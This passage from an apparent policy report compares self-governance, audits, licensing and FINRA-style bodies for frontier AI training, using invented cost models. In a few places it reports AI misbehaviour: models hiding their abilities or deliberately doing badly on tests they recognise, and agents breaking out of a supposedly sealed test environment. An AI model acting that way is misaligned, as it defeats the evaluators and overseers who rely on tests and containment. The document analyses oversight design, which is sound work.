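| 1. Clear boundaries | Carries over for now | A state has to decide who is covered and deal with newcomers and foreign rivals |
| 2. Rules fit conditions, and duties match benefits | Carries over in part | Duties have to reflect the danger to outsiders as well as the members' gains |
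| 3. Users help make the rules | Fails as written | People at risk need a vote on how much danger is acceptable |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Fails as written | Monitors have to answer to the public, and no developer should control its own |
| 5. Graduated penalties | Carries over for paperwork and minor breaches | A dangerous run has to stop at the first detection |
| 6. Cheap dispute resolution | Carries over well | A panel needs confidential access and technical staff |
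| 7. State recognition | Too weak | A state has to authorise joint limits and supervise them |
| 8. Nested layers | Carries over, though its field evidence is the weakest | The outer layers need real knowledge and power |

Developers could start with the dispute panel, which would require the least new law. In February 2026, nobody with authority could quickly say whether OpenAI's framework had required stronger safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A panel could have read the confidential evidence, ruled within days and published its interpretation for other developers to follow. The panel would probably have raised few antitrust problems, because interpreting a company's existing promises doesn't limit how much anyone may train.

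## Comparing the three, alone and combined

A dispute panel could determine what a developer had promised, but not whether promises, permits or audits would best protect the public. Researchers have published two broad comparisons of the options, one of how well each would work and one of whether a government could carry it out.

### Two earlier comparisons

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared four ways to get developers to protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. It drew on existing US security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and on 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The study counts seven sets of rules but lists eight.

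| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Government approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The top row comes closest to licensing, because a developer would need an agency's approval for its security plan, and the agency could halt training after serious violations. Outside auditors do much of the checking in both middle rows, though independent audit has no row of its own.

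These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on companies' security to say which approach works best. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. They rate the burden of industry certification as low in their summary but moderate in a later table. They also looked only at security, but a well-guarded model can still be dangerous to train.

The failures they describe are more informative than the ratings. The federal office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. In the payment-card industry, which regulates itself, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. When the programme that approves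 cloud services for federal use fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. A slow AI licensing agency could likewise delay careful developers while others bypassed it.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed the feasibility of four common proposals by asking whether experts agreed on the necessary technical methods and whether an agency could run the scheme. They found problems on both counts with every proposal.

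| Proposal | Technical problem | Institutional problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to check what companies disclose |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Too many models, evasion, and poor coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | It is hard to set a standard without knowing how people will use a model | Supervision and enforcement are difficult |
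| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to find | Auditors may lose their independence |

Guha and colleagues also warned that licensing could entrench established companies and that good audits are expensive. They covered AI in general and left political obstacles aside, so they don't rank the proposals for frontier training. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short brief on the same research, estimates that licensing would take months, if not years, to set up. It adds that incident reports and audits under government oversight would let officials learn about the risks without a drastic increase in staff. That is a good reason to start with audits, but audits that are easy to set up may still miss too many dangers.

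### Adding audit to the cost example

The earlier cost example had 20 training runs a year, one of them dangerous, and a cost of $2 billion for each false stop. Suppose that under a legally required audit, developers and auditors together miss 40 percent of dangerous runs, and developers pause 5 percent of safe runs over findings that turn out to be harmless. Suppose also that the audits cost $0.3 billion a year and that capture and abuse add $0.5 billion. These figures are invented, on the assumption that developers usually act on what the auditor reports.

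| Yearly cost in the invented case ($ billion) | Self-governance | Audit | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any harm H per missed danger | 0.6 × H + 0.86 | 0.4 × H + 2.7 | 0.3 × H + 12 |
| If H is $5 billion | 3.9 | 4.7 | 13.5 |
| If H is $50 billion | 30.9 | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| If H is $150 billion | 90.9 | 62.7 | 57.0 |

Self-governance is cheapest when a missed danger does less than about $9 billion of harm, audit from there to about $93 billion, and licensing above that.

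Audit also limits the cost of a wrong guess about H. If H is anywhere from $5 billion to $150 billion, audit would cost at most $5.7 billion a year more than the cheapest option. The maximum is $9.6 billion for licensing and about $34 billion for self-governance. But if H were $500 billion, audit would cost about $41 billion a year more than licensing.

These results depend on the auditor's honesty. If auditors need the developers' goodwill to stay in business and the share of dangerous runs they miss rises to 55 percent, audit is cheapest only when H is between $36.8 billion and $37.2 billion. If the share rises any further, either self-governance or licensing is cheaper than audit at every value of H.

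The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the invented case | Audit beats self-governance when H is above | Licensing beats audit when H is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.2 billion | $93.0 billion |
| Licensing stops 10 percent of safe runs instead of 25 | $9.2 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Audit stops 15 percent of safe runs instead of 5 | $28.2 billion | $55.0 billion |
| Audit misses 50 percent of dangerous runs instead of 40 | $18.4 billion | $46.5 billion |
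| Licensing misses 20 percent of dangerous runs instead of 30 | $9.2 billion | $46.5 billion |
| 1 percent of runs are dangerous instead of 5 | $47.2 billion | $481.0 billion |
| 10 percent of runs are dangerous instead of 5 | $4.5 billion | $44.5 billion |

The share of dangerous runs has the largest effect. Multiplying it by H gives the expected harm from one unchecked run, which determines the ranking. In every version of the example that changes only the share of dangerous runs, audit becomes the cheapest option when this expected harm reaches roughly $0.5 billion, and licensing does when it reaches $4.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Informed people could easily disagree about the expected harm by a factor of 100, which matters far more than any likely error in the false-stop rates.

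A government can't choose how dangerous training is, but it can widen the range in which audit is worthwhile by getting better auditors.

### Two checks can share a blind spot

Governments can also combine arrangements. Suppose a developer's own checks miss 60 percent of dangerous runs and an auditor misses 40 percent. If their failures are unrelated, 24 percent of dangerous runs (0.6 × 0.4) get past both. Adding an agency that misses 30 percent on its own would cut this to about 7 percent, if its failures are also unrelated to the others'.

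Multiplying the miss rates works only if the auditor is as good at finding the dangers the developer missed as those the developer caught. Suppose 30 percent of dangerous runs produce a model that hides its abilities whenever anyone tests it. The developer, auditor and agency all miss every one of these, but their overall miss rates stay the same. The developer and auditor together now miss about 34 percent of dangerous runs. Adding the agency lowers that only to 30 percent, the same as the agency's miss rate alone.

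Shared evidence is one source of such blind spots. A second team reading the partly disguised transcripts of the Hugging Face breach could easily make the same mistakes as the first. Adding reviewers also won't help find an event in a log that never recorded it.

Shared tests have a similar effect. A developer can train a model to pass a well-known test, and the model will then pass no matter who runs the test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models sometimes deliberately do badly on tests they recognise. It also warns that a method of bypassing one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has time to respond, so one unknown flaw could cause several failures at once.

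Reviewers can share habits too, especially when one organisation, such as METR, does much of the outside review at several developers. Each reviewer may also take less care if another will check the same training run later.

A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. The auditor could get computing logs from the data centre's operator, write its own secret tests and interview staff the developer didn't select. A government could estimate how often both checks miss the same faults by planting 20 faults in a model and giving it to both teams. If the developer misses 12, the auditor misses 8 and their failures are unrelated, about 5 faults should get past both. If the developer's 12 include all 8 that the auditor missed, the developer's check has added nothing to the auditor's.

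Mehta proposes a measure of testing that gives less credit for weak access. An hour with full access to a model's internal workings counts as one hour, while an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2. A thousand hours of public testing would count for less than 300 hours with full access. Mehta would also give less credit for testing by people who depend on the developer and for hours spent repeating other people's tests. The weights are placeholders, but counting only hours or reviewers makes shallow, repetitive testing look better than it is.

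### Who needs to agree before a run stops?

When two bodies check a run, lawmakers have to decide whether either can stop it alone. The next table combines the audit and licensing error rates from the cost example, assuming for simplicity that the two bodies' errors are unrelated and that the auditor's objections can stop a run.

| Rule | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 40% | 5% |
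| Licensing alone | 30% | 25% |
| Either body can stop a run | 12% | 29% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 58% | 1% |

If each missed danger does $100 billion of harm, letting either the licensing agency or the auditor stop a run costs about $26 billion a year, including the running costs and abuse of both. Licensing alone costs $42 billion. Requiring both to agree before stopping a run costs about $62 billion, slightly more than leaving developers to govern themselves. But if the auditor catches nothing the agency would have missed, letting either body stop a run costs about $44 billion, which is worse than licensing alone.

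If the law lets a state agency act only on an auditor's finding, the auditor and the agency must both agree that a run is dangerous. The agency would have the auditor's evidence, so it would probably confirm most of the real dangers the auditor found. Even if it confirmed 90 percent of them, the two together would miss 46 percent of dangerous runs. The agency therefore also needs the power to act on incident reports, whistleblowers and its own tests.

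Audit findings are still a good way for an agency to decide where to look first. With the error rates above, an auditor would flag only one or two runs a year. Even the overworked agency in the earlier licensing example, which had 60 decisions to make and time for about 35, could examine those runs first.

The law also has to specify what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a run would continue if the Commerce Secretary hesitated after an auditor reported an imminent catastrophic risk. The law could instead require an automatic 14-day pause after such a report, unless the agency lifted it. At the cost of delay used earlier, a mistaken pause would cost about $0.8 billion. But an automatic pause would make an honest report more expensive for the developer, which would have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Auditors should therefore be assigned rather than chosen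 by the developer.

Mehta writes that "discovering a risk is not tantamount to acting on it". In Mehta's design, a government clearing house sends each report to a group responsible for that kind of danger, such as hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. The group has already agreed how to respond, for example by cutting a model off from the network or withdrawing staff access. Deciding this in advance saves time and makes it harder for a company to negotiate after its model has failed a test.

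### An industry body under state supervision

American stockbrokers already work under a mixture of self-governance and licensing. Thomas (2026) describes this system and argues for an AI version in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Every firm has to belong, and industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has to approve FINRA's rules and requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

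Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need approval first and usually take a few months. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend or permanently bar firms. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants Congress to create a supervising agency for AI and make membership of an industry body compulsory for frontier developers. That body would be the Frontier Model Forum, which every major frontier developer except xAI has joined. The forum might require extra tests of any model that scored above a threshold on a biological-weapons test, and block the model's release if the results were poor. If the forum failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

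This would remove several obstacles to self-governance. A careless developer couldn't opt out, and rivals could set joint safety rules without breaking antitrust law. The body could also pay industry wages and update its tests quickly. FINRA's budget is 130 times that of the federal AI testing centre, so a body much smaller than FINRA could still have far more staff than the centre has now.

Some developers already support the idea. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that by mid-September OpenAI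 was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google. But even a body the industry set up itself would need a law, partly to avoid accusations of collusion, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026).

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Thomas answers a similar worry by saying that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford to follow the rules. That is probably true of paperwork and testing, but members could also write a rule against something only their rivals do, such as publishing model weights. Hassabis suggested giving developers of open models a place on the board, which would help if they had enough votes to affect its decisions.

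Finance also shows how a self-regulator can neglect outsiders. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulatory body was supposed to protect those investors. After the scandal, the SEC required more varied governing boards, with some seats reserved for the public. Thomas would give every AI developer a seat, so a body with 12 member developers would need at least 13 independent directors for an outside majority. Those directors would also need their own technical staff.

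Steele also looks to finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), but gives self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role and argues that they can't replace public oversight. Thomas agrees that the government needs the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to a private body. But the government may not know enough to use that authority well. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who studied whether an AI version of FINRA would be constitutional, argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the dangers or judging developers' safeguards. The agency overseeing the self-regulatory body would therefore have to overrule the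 industry on technical questions it had left to the industry because it lacked the expertise. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, is in a better position because its budget is slightly larger than FINRA's.

The AI versions also focus on release. They would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during a test, unless the body's rules also covered training and internal use.

### Examiners who stay in the building

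Banking uses a different combination. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site for long periods. They read internal records, question managers and can demand changes, and their agency can restrict the bank's business. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. This is the main difference from the evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom the companies agreed to let in.

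A resident AI examiner could follow a training run from the first plan to internal use. This would suit work that changes from week to week better than a yearly audit or a single permit, and most runs would not have to wait in a queue. An examiner who noticed that engineers had switched off a monitoring system could ask about it that day. But examiners who spend years with the same colleagues may start to share their view of which risks are normal, so the agency should rotate examiners regularly and have a separate team repeat some of their work.

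Examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but were slow to force the bank to fix them.

Bank regulators avoid some of these arguments by making requirements rise automatically with risk. A bank with riskier loans has to fund itself with more of its owners' money, which absorbs losses. Mehta suggests something similar for models used inside AI companies, because they are often the most capable and among the least regulated. A model's score would be

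C × A × R

C is the computing used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is how independently the model can act, from 0 to 1, compared with the most independent system in the industry. R is how many users and other systems it could affect, on the same scale. For a hypothetical model with a C of 2 × 10^26, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.1, the score is 10^25. If the company connects the model to twice as many systems, the score doubles. A higher score would bring tighter network isolation, more independent testing or slower deployment, without anyone first having to convince others that they were needed.

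The score could still be badly wrong. A model in a sealed test environment has an R close to zero, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly sealed one in July. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models, which helps if it is high enough. Because A is relative to the industry's most independent system, a model's score could fall when a rival released a more independent one, even though the first model had become no safer. Examiners would have to check all three inputs, since a developer would benefit from underestimating them.

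### What to build first

Developers can start keeping common records, reporting incidents and admitting outside evaluators within months. OpenAI, for example, announced its four outside assessments about two months after Altman promised access. Regulators should start with records and incident reports, because auditors, examiners and licensing officials will all need them. Governments may have emergency powers they can use immediately, as the United States did when it held back Claude Fable 5, but without published criteria those powers are a poor substitute for a working system.

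Other arrangements need an institution before they can start. New York's new office can begin work in January 2027, California plans to register auditors during that year, and Illinois's mandatory audits start in 2028. A supervised industry body would need an act of Congress and an agency able to supervise it. Licensing would need reviewers, standards and an appeals process before the first developer applied.

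A new agency could practise before it received a veto over training runs. For a year it could review real runs, let them continue except in an emergency, and record which ones it would have stopped and how long each decision took. If two of its teams often disagreed about the same run, or took six months to decide, Congress would learn that before the agency's mistakes delayed anyone. The agency could then begin with permits for the few largest runs.

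Adopting a weak system first could also delay a better one. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a body with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. Congress made such standards enforceable only in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. But Mitch and colleagues note that the industry body itself had asked for legal powers, and that it already had standards and experience when it got them. The voluntary system may have both delayed the law and made it easier to carry out.

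The cost example can be extended to show how much delay to licensing would be acceptable in exchange for using audit in the meantime. Suppose a missed danger does $100 billion of harm and a good licensing agency takes two years to build. The agency would miss 20 percent of dangerous runs, stop 10 percent of safe ones and cost about $26 billion a year in total. Until it is ready, self-governance would cost about $61 billion a year and audit about $43 billion. Using audit instead of self-governance for those two years would save about $36 billion, enough to justify audit even if it delayed the agency by up to 2.2 years. If the auditors were captured and missed 55 percent of dangerous runs, audit would save only about $6 billion over the two years, and a delay of more than ten weeks would cancel the benefit.

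Early laws can also hinder later ones, as the FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules might. Companies with an audit certificate may tell legislators that the problem is solved, and auditors will have a financial interest in keeping the existing system.

An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the audit system, but it could leave nothing in its place. The federal security programme for chemical plants lost its legal authority in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce it. A better law would require permits for the largest training runs if Congress hasn't renewed or replaced the audit system after three years. Developers who disliked permits would have a reason to make the audits work.
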